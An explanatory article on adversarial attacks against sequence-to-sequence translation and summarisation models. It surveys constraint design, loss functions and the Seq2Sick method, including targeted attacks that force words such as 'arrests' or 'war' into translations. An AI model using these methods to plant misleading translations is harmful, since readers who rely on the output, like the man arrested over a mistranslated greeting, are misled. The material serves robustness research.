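# Adversarial attacks on sequence-to-sequence models under content constraints

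## Encoder-decoder models and the problem of attacking them

An encoder-decoder model, or sequence-to-sequence model, is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a German one, an article into a summary, or a recording into a transcript. An adversarial attack on such a model is an automated search for an input that makes the model fail in a way the attacker has specified in advance. The input the search returns is called an adversarial input. A content constraint is a rule about what that input may, must or must not say. A typical constraint requires it to mean the same as the sentence the attacker started from. Researchers have run such attacks since about 2018, mainly on translation models and mainly to find their weaknesses.

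### How the model turns one sentence into another

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), an early attack on these models, gives the example of the English sentence "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order". The German output should be "Polizist hilft Demonstranten, die Versammlung in Ordnung zu halten".

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a long vector of numbers that represents the token.

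The encoder combines these vectors. In the recurrent networks that Cheng and colleagues describe, it works from left to right and computes $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the embedding of the current token and $h_{t-1}$ is the state from the tokens before it. The last state becomes the context vector $c$, so a single vector has to represent the whole sentence. Newer models use the Transformer architecture, which removes this bottleneck because its encoder passes on one vector per token. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that encoder self-attention relates the input tokens to one another, decoder self-attention does the same for the output tokens, and cross-attention connects the output to the input. Because of encoder self-attention, the vector for "helps" depends on who is helping whom.

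The decoder produces the translation one token at a time. At step $t$ it takes the previous output token and the encoder's result, and computes a logit, or raw score, for every item in the vocabulary:

$$z_t = g(y_{t-1}, c), \qquad p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t)$$

The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. After "Polizist", the word "hilft" (helps) should get the highest probability. Every other word in the vocabulary also gets a probability, including "verhaftet" (arrests). An attacker who wants the German to report an arrest has to change the English until "verhaftet" has the highest probability.

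A decoding rule chooses the output words from the decoder's probabilities. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps the $k$ best partial translations, ranked by the product of their token probabilities, extends all of them, and again keeps the best $k$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decoder gives "Polizist" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "Ein" (a) 0.4, that the best continuation of "Polizist" has probability 0.5, and that "Polizist" follows "Ein" with probability 0.9. Greedy search chooses "Polizist" first, and its two-word output has probability 0.25. Beam search with $k = 2$ also keeps "Ein" and finds "Ein Polizist", which has probability 0.36. This matters to an attacker whose loss uses the logits at each step, because the most probable word at one step can still be missing from the final beam.

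### Where these models are in use

Translation was the main use of encoder-decoder models, but large language models have taken over most of it. The latter are usually decoder-only, meaning that one module handles input and output as a single stream of tokens. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 submissions to the 2025 round of WMT, the main yearly translation contest, used large language models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 round in which language models both produce the candidate translations and judge them in pairs.

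Encoder-decoder translators are still being built and tested, though. NLLB-200, Meta's model for 200 languages, ran in the 2025 contest as a baseline. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), which used automatic scoring, ranked it 31st of 37 systems from English into Egyptian Arabic but 13th of 35 into Bhojpuri, where it placed ahead of a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Meta has since built translators for 1,600 languages in both designs, described in *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026). The encoder-decoder version translates from those 1,600 languages into about 250.

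In speech recognition, the WMT25 organisers transcribed their audio clips with Whisper-large-v3, an encoder-decoder model from OpenAI. There is less evidence of such use in summarisation. When Google's researchers announced *T5Gemma* in July 2025, they listed summarisation first among the tasks at which encoder-decoder models often excel, and said that the architecture had received little attention. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that decoder-only models have largely replaced it for general-purpose work.

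Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to the success of the GPT models rather than to any lack of capability in the older design. They trained encoder-decoder and decoder-only models at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models made better use of computing power during pretraining, but after instruction tuning the two kinds performed about equally well, and the encoder-decoder models were considerably more efficient to run. This efficiency keeps the design in use in small models such as Google's *T5Gemma 2*, which comes in sizes from about 370 million to 7 billion parameters and is intended to run on users' own devices. An attack on an encoder-decoder model in 2026 therefore most likely targets a specialised translator, a speech recogniser or a small local model rather than a leading chatbot.

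### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if the embedding of one input token moved slightly in some direction. With black-box access, the attacker can only send in text and see the output. Commercial services are black boxes. For example, the translation systems that Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) attacked in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* returned translations without probabilities.

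Keeping a model's parameters secret does not fully protect it from white-box attacks, because an attacker can train an imitation, attack that, and try the resulting inputs on the original. Wallace and colleagues trained imitations of Google, Bing and Systran on translations collected from those systems. They estimated that the data could cost as little as $10. On English-German news, the imitations came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a score of overlap with human translations. Some of the inputs produced by white-box attacks on the imitations also fooled the commercial systems, as of April 2020.

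Attacks also differ in their goal for the output. An untargeted attack on a translation model aims to preserve the meaning of the source sentence while making the translation very different from the correct one. A targeted attack aims to insert particular words into the translation or keep them out. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) draw this distinction in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*. A targeted attack that focuses on chosen words is called a keyword attack.

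The weakest untargeted goal, which counts any difference from the original output as success, is close to worthless. Cheng and colleagues left it out of their experiments because their method could reach 100% success on it, and the only change might be to a minor word such as "the". Their attacks instead aimed for an output that shares no word with the original, or for one that contains every word on a chosen list.

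### BLEU, chrF and perplexity

BLEU, one of three scores used throughout this literature, measures how many of an output's one- to four-word sequences also occur in a reference translation, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. It runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more overlap.

chrF makes a similar comparison on sequences of characters, and weighs how much of the output matches the reference against how much of the reference the output covers. A wrong word ending costs less under chrF than under BLEU, and a variant, chrF++, adds short word sequences to the count.

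Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens at every step. More fluent text usually has lower perplexity.

Word overlap is a poor measure of meaning. In the German sentence about the policeman, replacing "hilft" ("helps") with "verhaftet" ("arrests") still gives a BLEU score of about 78 against the original. For comparison, Wallace and colleagues measured 32.9 for Bing's translator against human references on a standard news test. An attack that counts a low BLEU score as success would miss this change in meaning but count a harmless paraphrase. Alastruey and colleagues write that BLEU and chrF++ fail to capture whether a translation conveys the meaning. In their WMT25 ranking, Kocmi and colleagues warn that both metrics correlate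 poorly with human judgment. They still had to use chrF++ for Bhojpuri, so NLLB's good ranking there is weak evidence.

### Why text is hard to attack

An attacker can shift every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but text is discrete. The smallest possible change to "helps" is a different letter, and the next smallest is a different word. A reader can see either change, and either may alter the sentence's meaning. Discreteness also makes the gradient less useful. The gradient gives a direction in which to move an embedding, but almost every point in that direction lies between word embeddings and corresponds to no text.

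The outputs also make these models difficult to attack. A classifier with ten labels gives the attacker nine wrong answers to aim for, whereas a translator with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the size Zhang and colleagues used, can in principle produce about $10^{45}$ different ten-token outputs. An attacker who wants one exact sentence is looking for a target that occupies what Cheng and colleagues call "nearly zero volume in search space". The same input can also have many correct translations, so a changed output does not necessarily mean that the model made an error.

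Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are intrinsically more robust than image classifiers, because the changes needed to fool them are larger and easier to notice. They may be right, but the size of the change also depends on the search, and a better search might find smaller changes.

### Why the input needs rules

Suppose again that the attacker wants "verhaftet" to appear in the German translation. The attacker can easily do this by writing "policeman arrests protesters", but the translation is then correct. If the attacker may write anything, a changed output is not evidence that the model made a mistake, because the meaning of the input may have changed too.

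Sarizadeh and colleagues point out that even a subtle edit can change what the correct translation is, which makes it hard to tell how much damage an attack has done. Their example is a film review that calls a film bleak and desperate. Replacing "desperate" with "upsetting" led an English-French model to produce a phrase meaning light and moving. This is a translation error, since the edited English is still damning. A different attack on the same review also replaced "bleak" with "melancholy". The resulting French was correct, but the automatic classifier misjudged its sentiment. An evaluation that relied on that classifier would have counted both attacks as successes.

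A translation error can be real even if the attack changes the meaning of the input. In one of the attacks by Wallace and colleagues, a small change to a temperature in an English sentence made Google's translator give a figure some 30 degrees Fahrenheit too low. The change slightly altered the sentence's meaning, but the German was wrong for the new sentence too. However, somebody has to check each such output against the altered input, because no reference translation exists for it. If the input keeps its meaning, the old reference still applies and a program can do the checking, which is much of the practical case for content constraints.

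In October 2017, Facebook's automatic translation accidentally made the kind of error that constrained attacks try to cause. A Palestinian construction worker had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". The software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to the Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, and that police released him after discovering the mistake during questioning. The colloquial greeting and "hurt them" differ by a single letter, according to Magid, but nobody seems to have established publicly why the software failed.

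No attacker was involved. Any reader of Arabic would have seen a greeting, but the people who acted on the post saw only the translation. If the man had written a threat, the same translation would have been accurate. Wallace and colleagues cite the case and worry that an attacker could search systematically for such failures, which the public occasionally finds by accident.

### The general form of an attack

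Most of these attacks fit one formula. Let $x$ be the original input, $f$ the model, and $L$ an attack loss that gets smaller as the output comes closer to what the attacker wants. Let $C(x)$ be the set of inputs that satisfy the constraints. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{x'} \; L(f(x')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' \in C(x)$$

In the running example, $L$ is low when "verhaftet" has the top logit at some position in the output, and $C(x)$ contains only English sentences in which the policeman still helps the protesters. A hard constraint is a rule that no accepted input may break, while a soft constraint is a penalty inside the objective. Cheng and colleagues start from a soft constraint and minimise $L(X + \delta) + \lambda R(\delta)$, where $X$ holds the input embeddings, $\delta$ is the change to them and $R$ measures its size. A small $\lambda$ makes success more likely and the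 changes bigger. Because the search can always accept a larger penalty in order to succeed, a high success rate means little unless the size of the penalty is also known.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for attacks on language models, splits every attack into four parts. The goal function checks from the output whether the attack has worked. For a translator, success might mean that no word of the original translation survives or that BLEU falls below a threshold. The transformations, or allowed changes, generate candidate inputs, for instance by swapping a word for a neighbour in embedding space or replacing a letter with a lookalike. The constraints determine which candidates are acceptable, and the search method determines which ones to try and in what order.

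Separating the search space from the search method is useful mainly for comparing attacks fairly. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space by the allowed changes and the constraints, and the search method only explores that space. If one attack scores higher than another but has looser constraints, the constraints may account for the whole difference.

Dividing attacks into these four parts also makes gaps easy to spot. Morris and colleagues did this for 16 published attacks, and only two had a goal function for output sequences. Their table lists no constraint for those two except a ban on replacing very common words such as "the", which applied to all 16. Any protection of meaning came from the allowed replacements, which were different inflections of the same word in one attack and neighbours in embedding space in the other. This protection is weak because, although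 one such swap may well preserve a sentence's meaning, neither attack checks whether the meaning is still the same after five.

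## Writing down what the adversarial input may say

The set of permitted inputs, $C(x)$, depends on the attacker's goal. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who has to get an illegal stream of a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers know what they are watching and tolerate odd cropping, so the altered video only has to keep the fight watchable. An attacker who hides a command to a voice assistant inside a television advertisement has no original to preserve, but the advertisement must sound normal to anyone in the room.

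Most attacks on translation models start from a given sentence and try to keep its meaning, but there are other properties to preserve as well. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sort the constraints on text attacks into four classes: meaning, grammar, overlap in characters, and non-suspicion, which means that readers don't suspect tampering. Their example is Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the meaning but not the grammar, while changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar but not the meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps both but looks out of place in a sonnet, which could make readers suspicious.

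### The rules and their formal statements

Each rule can be written as a test $C_j(x, x')$ that compares the original $x$ with the altered text $x'$ and returns true or false. The permitted set contains every text that passes all the tests. Below, $x_i$ is the $i$-th word of the original and $x'_i$ is the $i$-th word of the altered text.

| Constraint | Formal statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edit limit | $d(x, x') \le k$ | With $k = 1$, only one word of the sentence may change |
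| Nearest neighbours (kNN) | $x'_i \in \{x_i\} \cup N_{10}(x_i)$ for every $i$ | "helps" may become "aids" if "aids" is among its ten neighbours |
| Letter swaps (CharSwap) | $x'_i \in \{x_i\} \cup S(x_i)$ for every $i$ | "helps" may become "hepls" |
| Frozen words | $x'_i = x_i$ for every $i$ in a set $F$ | "helps" stays where it is |
| Banned words | $x'_i \notin B$ for every $i$ | "arrests" and "detains" may not occur |
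| Required content | every item in a set $R$ occurs in $x'$ | "protesters" must occur somewhere |
| Minimum language-model score | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(x'_t \mid x'_{<t}) \ge T$ | "policeman helps protesters to keep the of in order" fails |
| Similarity threshold | $\mathrm{sim}(x, x') \ge \tau$ | The two sentences must score at least 0.9 |
| Same class | $c(x') = c(x)$ | A negative film review stays negative |

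The distance $d$ in an edit limit can count changed words or changed characters. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, let some of their attacks edit up to 20% of the characters. This allows eleven edits in "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order", and five are enough to turn "helps" into "arrests". They therefore added a rule that a changed word must not be a real word. Without it, an attack could change one letter to turn the German "Nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), and "nude" would then be a correct translation.

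The names kNN and CharSwap come from *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019). Under kNN, the attack may replace a word only with one of its 10 nearest neighbours in the attacked model's embedding space. This is meant to keep the replacement related in meaning to the original word. Choosing a nearby word also suits gradient-based attacks, because gradients predict the effects of small changes in the embedding better than those of large ones.

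CharSwap swaps two adjacent letters inside a word of at least four letters, leaving the first and last letters in place. It keeps swapping, up to a set number of tries, until the result is not in the model's vocabulary. If that fails, or if the word is too short, it repeats the last letter. For example, "to" becomes "too" and, because that is a word, then "tooo". Readers usually understand such misspellings easily. In tests, both rules preserved more of the source sentence than unrestricted replacement did.

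Freezing keeps a word in its position. TextAttack's ban on replacing very common words is one example, and Morris and colleagues also provide versions that freeze words below a certain length, words the attack has already changed, or everything after a certain point in the text. Requiring content is less strict, since "protesters" could move to the end of the sentence or appear in a different one. Gilmer and colleagues call this content-constrained input and include computer code, such as malicious software that may change its form as long as it still performs the same function.

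The difficulty with a ban is knowing which words to list. If the attacker wants "verhaftet" in the German output, the list should contain every English word that "verhaftet" could correctly translate, and a bilingual dictionary can supply them. In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an English-Chinese dictionary to identify attacks that simply inserted the target word's English equivalent into the input.

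Similarity thresholds usually rely on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors can represent single words or whole sentences. A common alternative is BERTScore, which compares two sentences token by token. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, use its recall form:

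$$R(x, x') = \sum_i w_i \max_j \, v_i^\top v'_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th original token in its context, $v'_j$ is that of the $j$-th altered token, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for rare words. The score is the weighted average of each original token's similarity to its closest match in the altered sentence. Attacks often combine such thresholds. One setting in *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word, a BERTScore of at least 0.9 between the sentences, and the same part of speech.

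### Hard and soft constraints

Any of the scores above can serve as a hard or a soft constraint. Let $\rho(x, x')$ be a distance that grows as the altered text moves away from the original. The hard version is a limit, $\rho(x, x') \le \epsilon$. The soft version adds $\lambda \, \rho(x, x')$ to the attack loss, so $\lambda$ sets a price on distance. Suppose that the attacker wants "verhaftet" in the output and that three candidates have these invented values:

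| Candidate | Attack loss $L$ | Distance $\rho$ | Total at $\lambda = 4$ | Total at $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| policeman helps protesters… | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| policeman aids protesters… | 3.5 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| policeman arrests protesters… | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 6.5 |

At $\lambda = 4$, changing "aids" to "arrests" lowers the attack loss by 3.0 and raises the weighted penalty by only 2.0, so the search chooses "arrests" and loses the original meaning. At $\lambda = 10$, the penalty rises by 5.0 and the search keeps "aids". The choice switches at $\lambda = 6$, a value nobody knows before running the attack. A hard limit of $\rho \le 0.3$ rejects "arrests" however low its loss is.

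A large weight gives some protection. The unaltered sentence has distance 0 and total $L(x)$, so the best candidate's total is at most $L(x)$. If the attack loss is never negative, the best candidate's distance is therefore at most $L(x)/\lambda$. In the example, this limit is 0.5 at $\lambda = 10$, which rules out "arrests". But the limit grows with $L(x)$, so it is loosest for the sentences that start furthest from the attacker's goal.

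The penalty for breaking a content rule can be smaller than the gain from breaking it. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, penalise the cosine distance between each original token and its replacement, averaged over the sentence. Their English-French test sentences have an average length of 27. In a sentence of 27 tokens, replacing one token with an unrelated one, at distance 1, raises the average distance by 1/27. At their highest penalty weight of 10, this adds 0.37 to the loss. Their attack loss is the negative logarithm of the keyword's probability, so doubling that probability, for example from 1% to 2%, lowers the loss by 0.69, which more than offsets the penalty for one unrelated word.

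When the attack fails at a penalty weight of 10, Sadrizadeh and colleagues try again at 4 and then at 1. This is a sensible way to find successes, but the resulting success rate combines attacks made under three different penalties, and the most resistant sentences get the weakest one. The attack put the French word for "war" into 99% of translations with an average similarity of 0.83, but that average does not show how much the most heavily altered inputs differed from the originals.

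Researchers accept these problems because a soft penalty has a gradient, while a hard test returns only yes or no, which gives gradient descent no direction. Guo and colleagues therefore add two penalties to their objective, one for improbable text and one for low BERTScore. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also uses a weighted perplexity penalty, in an attack on text classifiers.

An attack can also combine penalties with hard rules. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng and colleagues combine their penalty with a hard rule that every vector in the final input must belong to a real word. *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (He and Glass, 2018) uses a language-model penalty to steer the search towards plausible text and switches it off once the text reaches a fixed threshold. An input counts only if it reaches that threshold, however strong the attack is. An attack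 can also generate many candidates under soft penalties and discard the unacceptable ones at the end. Guo and colleagues mention this option but don't use it in their experiments.

### How far the rules shrink the search

Without "the", the policeman sentence has eight words. Suppose that the attacker replaces exactly three of them and that the vocabulary has 40,000 words, as in the word-based models of Michel and colleagues. There are 56 ways to choose the three positions and about 40,000 options for each, which gives

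$$\binom{8}{3} \times 40{,}000^3 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{15}$$

candidates. At a thousand translations per second, trying them all would take more than 110,000 years. With kNN each word has only 10 possible replacements:

$$\binom{8}{3} \times 10^3 = 56{,}000.$$

This takes 56 seconds. If the attacker also freezes "helps", seven words remain. There are 35 ways to choose three of them, so the number of candidates drops to 35,000. Freezing "to" and "in" as well leaves five words and 10,000 candidates.

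The edit limit also affects how many altered texts are possible. If each of $W$ words has $T$ possible replacements and any number of words may change, there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts, according to *Searching for a Search Method*. For eight words with ten replacements each, that is about 214 million.

Banning five synonyms of "arrests" from a vocabulary of 40,000 removes only about 0.04% of the $3.6 \times 10^{15}$ candidates. But the removed candidates include the ones that would make "verhaftet" a correct translation, and an attack that can choose any words will tend to find them. The size of the search space therefore helps estimate how much computation a search needs, but it is a poor guide to whether the results are meaningful.

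The choice of permitted word swaps affects how often attacks succeed. *Searching for a Search Method* tested the same greedy search against the same sentiment classifier on Yelp reviews, using different sets of permitted swaps. The attack succeeded on 39.5% of reviews when replacements came from a word's neighbours in a vector space and had to pass a word-similarity test, and on 93.2% when they came from HowNet, a lexical database, with no word-similarity test.

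### Exact checks and proxies

A program can check some rules with certainty by counting edits, comparing a frozen position with the original, or looking a word up in a list. It cannot check meaning or fluency with certainty, so attacks use a proxy, a quantity that usually correlates with the property. Human readers can judge these properties directly. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports separate human judgments of whether a text still deserves its original label and whether it looks altered.

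Even an exact rule can fail to control meaning. A ban on "arrests" and its dictionary synonyms still allows "takes into custody". A rule that the word "order" must stay is satisfied by "the assembly placed an order", even if "order" meant something else in the original sentence. The kNN rule is exact about which word vectors count as neighbors, but closeness between vectors is only a proxy for similarity in meaning. In one of Michel and colleagues' examples, it allowed the French word for "why" to be replaced with the word for "interrogate".

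Edit counts are an especially weak proxy for meaning. Guo and colleagues point out that a single edit, inserting "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The recall form of BERTScore also has trouble with this case, because it matches each original token to a token in the new sentence, and all the original tokens are still there after the insertion. The added word can lower the score only by changing the vectors of the words around it.

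Thresholds on word and sentence vectors work better, but only if they are strict. Morris and colleagues reevaluated TextFooler, an attack on classifiers that replaces words with supposed synonyms and applies both kinds of threshold. It changed "surprisingly romantic ride", a description of a film, to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". "Motorbike" is related to "ride", but not in the sense used here. Human judges rated whether such changes preserved the meaning, and their average score was 3.28 on a scale where 4 means "agree".

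Morris and colleagues then raised the thresholds to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, levels they had tuned on human judgments, and added an automatic grammar checker. Average ratings rose to about 4. On five datasets, the success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Most of TextFooler's original success therefore depended on changes that the stricter rules exclude, though some of the lost attacks were probably valid, since a threshold of 0.98 also rejects good paraphrases.

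Grammar checkers miss text that is grammatical but strange, such as TextFooler's change of "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". With the stricter rules, judges correctly distinguished real reviews from altered ones 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2% but still above the 50% expected from guessing.

A language-model score doesn't measure whether a changed sentence keeps its meaning. Changing "policeman helps protesters" to "policeman arrests protesters" alters the meaning but may well make the sentence more probable. Averaging the score over words can also let a bizarre word through. He and Glass set their threshold at the average score of real text, which was about −4.1 per word for one set of technical-support chats. A nine-word sentence with eight words at −3 and one bizarre word at −12 averages −4.0, so it passes.

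A class label is the coarsest proxy for an input's meaning. A classifier that sorts news by topic would put a sentence about a policeman helping someone in the same category as one about a policeman arresting someone. The classifier can also make mistakes, which cause a constraint based on it to wrongly accept or reject inputs.

### Why input rules and output goals need separate statements

In their reevaluation, Morris and colleagues write the attacker's goal as $G(F, x')$, where $F$ is the model, and each constraint as $C_j(x, x')$. The constraints do not include the model, so anyone can check whether an input satisfies them without running it. Researchers can also change the goal while keeping the constraints fixed, or vice versa.

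An attack may require a high score on the input and a low score on the output, using the same metric. For example, an untargeted attack can require a high BLEU score between the original and altered English sentences, to keep the input close to the original, and a low BLEU score between their German translations, to show damage. The requirement "The attack must achieve a BLEU score of 40" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies which two texts are compared. Class constraints can also be opposite for the input and output. The attack by Sarizadeh and colleagues must keep a review negative in English while making its French translation positive.

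Some requirements sound like content constraints but are part of the attack's goal. When Ebrahimi and colleagues try to delete one word from a translation, they count the attack as a success only if the rest of the translation stays largely intact. This requirement restricts the model's output but not which inputs the attacker may choose.

Goal and constraints conflict most directly in keyword attacks. A perfect translator would write "verhaftet" only if the English input meant that somebody was arrested. If the constraints keep the input's meaning fixed, the goal is impossible against such a translator, as it should be, because the attack is supposed to find errors. If the constraints let the meaning change, the attack can succeed without any translation error. An attack that removes a word from the output can do this by deleting its source word, which freezing that word prevents. An attack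 that inserts a word can do this by adding its equivalent to the input. Freezing one word doesn't prevent that, so the attacker needs to ban the equivalent from the input.

Input rules can also conflict. CharSwap misspells words while keeping the sentence readable, but a strict language-model threshold rejects misspellings. *Breaking BERT* (2025), on attacks against sentiment classifiers, describes how hard it is to keep the human label, the meaning and the fluency at once. If the combined rules leave no candidate except the original sentence, the attack fails against any model, so its failure is not evidence that the model is robust.

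One example from Sadrizadeh and colleagues combines several of these problems. The attacks aimed to get "programme" into the French translation of a sentence about a "rescue package". *Seq2Sick* replaced "package" with "Programs", which a ban would have prevented. The newer attack kept "package" but changed "bureaucracy" to "workforc", and the translator then wrote "programme de sauvetage". This input would pass the ban, though it no longer mentions bureaucracy. "Programme de sauvetage" is also a reasonable French translation of "rescue package", so the keyword appeared without a clear translation error.

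## Optimising in vector space and projecting back to words

Moving a word's embedding along the gradient usually leads to a point that belongs to no word. One family of white-box attacks temporarily allows such points, then replaces each vector with the embedding of a nearby real token, a step known as projection. Cheng and colleagues built Seq2Sick this way in 2018, and two attacks from 2023 modify parts of it.

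### A loss for a completely different output

Seq2Sick's non-overlapping attack aims for an output that differs from the original at every position. Let $s_t$ be the word at position $t$ of the original output, $M$ the number of positions and $z_t^{(y)}$ the logit of word $y$ at position $t$. The loss is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\Big\}$$

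Suppose that "hilft" has a logit of 7 at position 2 and its best rival has 5. The position then adds 2 to the loss, which the search can reduce by narrowing the gap. Once the rival leads by $\epsilon$, the term stops falling, so the search can reduce the loss only at the remaining positions. Losses with this cut-off are called hinge losses. A larger $\epsilon$ gives a more secure lead but takes more iterations.

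Cheng and colleagues describe the goal as an output that shares no words with the original, but both their loss and their success test compare the outputs only position by position. In one of their examples, the summary "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" became "a vision for the world", which reuses three of the original words in different positions. The test can even count a correct translation as a successful attack. If "Polizist hilft Demonstranten…" becomes "Ein Polizist hilft Demonstranten…", every word moves one place to the right and no position matches.

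### The keyword loss, with two keywords and three positions

For a single keyword $k$, the loss is

$$L = \min_{t} \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big\}$$

The difference inside the minimum is the keyword's deficit at position $t$, the amount by which its logit falls below the highest logit of any other word. The minimum selects the position with the smallest deficit, so the attacker doesn't have to choose where the keyword goes. With several keywords, the attack adds up their losses and succeeds only if all of them appear.

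The sum has a flaw, because two keywords may find the same position easiest. Suppose that the attacker wants both "Soldat" (soldier) and "verhaftet" (arrests) in a three-word output, and that "verhaftet" has already reached the top at position 2. The logits are invented:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary word | Polizist, 9 | hilft, 6 | Demonstranten, 8 |
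| Logit of "Soldat" | 6 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Logit of "verhaftet" | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Deficit of "Soldat" | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Deficit of "verhaftet" | 7 | −0.5 | 5 |

With $\epsilon = 0$, "verhaftet" contributes 0 and "Soldat" contributes 0.5, its deficit at position 2. The gradient therefore pushes "Soldat" up at position 2, where it can rank first only by displacing "verhaftet".

Cheng and colleagues solve this with a mask that sets the loss at a position to infinity if a keyword is already the top word there. The best remaining choice for "Soldat" is then position 1, with a deficit of 3, and the search moves towards "Soldat verhaftet Demonstranten".

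However, the printed formula applies the mask too broadly, to every keyword including the one that occupies the position. "Verhaftet" then gets no credit for position 2 and contributes 5, its deficit at position 3, so the total is 8 and the search is pushed towards producing a second "verhaftet". With only one keyword, the printed loss would jump up when that keyword appeared in the output. According to the accompanying text, the mask is for placing the *remaining* keywords. On that reading, "verhaftet" keeps its position and contributes 0, and the total is 3. Anyone who reimplements the attack should follow the text.

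### Getting back to real words

Cheng and colleagues attempted keyword attacks on 100 sentences from Gigaword, a collection of news text, by optimising the vectors freely and looking up the nearest words at the end. All 100 attempts failed.

For example, suppose three words lie on a line, with "helps" at 0, "aids" at 1 and "arrests" at 4, and the output changes for any value above 1.5. If the optimisation stops at 1.8, the output changes, but the nearest word is "aids", which is below the threshold. In real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions, the nearest word can be very far away. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that in recent language models, projecting an optimised vector to its nearest tokens made the attack ineffective because it moved the vector further than the attack could tolerate.

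Seq2Sick therefore makes real words a hard constraint and projects in every round. Its full objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(X + \delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\delta_i\| + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{w \in W} \|x_i + \delta_i - w\| \quad \text{subject to } x_i + \delta_i \in W$$

where $N$ is the number of input words, $\delta_i$ is the change to the vector of word $i$ and $W$ is the set of real word embeddings.

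The $\lambda_1$ term is a group lasso, which keeps most words unchanged by penalising the length of each word's change. Attacks on images often penalise the squared length instead. With a squared penalty, ten changes of length 0.1 add up to a penalty of 0.1, while a single change of length 1 has a penalty of 1, so the search spreads small changes over the whole sentence, and projection may then turn many of them into different words. With the group lasso, both options have a penalty of 1 and spreading has no advantage. In each round the algorithm also shortens every change by a fixed amount and sets any change shorter than that to zero. If the amount is 0.5, a change of length 0.4 disappears and one of length 5 shrinks to 4.5. Words that contribute little to the attack thus return to their original form.

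The $\lambda_2$ term pulls each vector towards the nearest real embedding, to keep the search out of empty regions where projection would change the vectors most. It is unclear how much this helps. The printed algorithm projects in every round, so each new gradient is computed at real embeddings, where the term is already zero, and none of the paper's tables shows results without it.

One round of the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, shortens the changes, takes a gradient step and moves every vector to the nearest embedding in $W$. The last step is the slowest because it compares each vector with the whole input vocabulary, though approximate search can speed it up.

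### What Seq2Sick achieved

Cheng and colleagues attacked two recurrent models with attention. One was a summariser trained on 380,000 pairs from Gigaword and tested on Gigaword and two smaller summarisation datasets, DUC2003 and DUC2004. The other was an English-German translator tested on 500 image captions from Multi30k. The table gives success rates, with the average number of changed input words in brackets.

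| Goal | Gigaword | DUC2003 | DUC2004 | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different at every position | 86.0% (2.17) | 85.2% (2.90) | 84.2% (2.50) | 89.4% (3.5) |
| One keyword | 99.8% (2.04) | 99.6% (2.25) | 99.6% (2.21) | 100% (1.8) |
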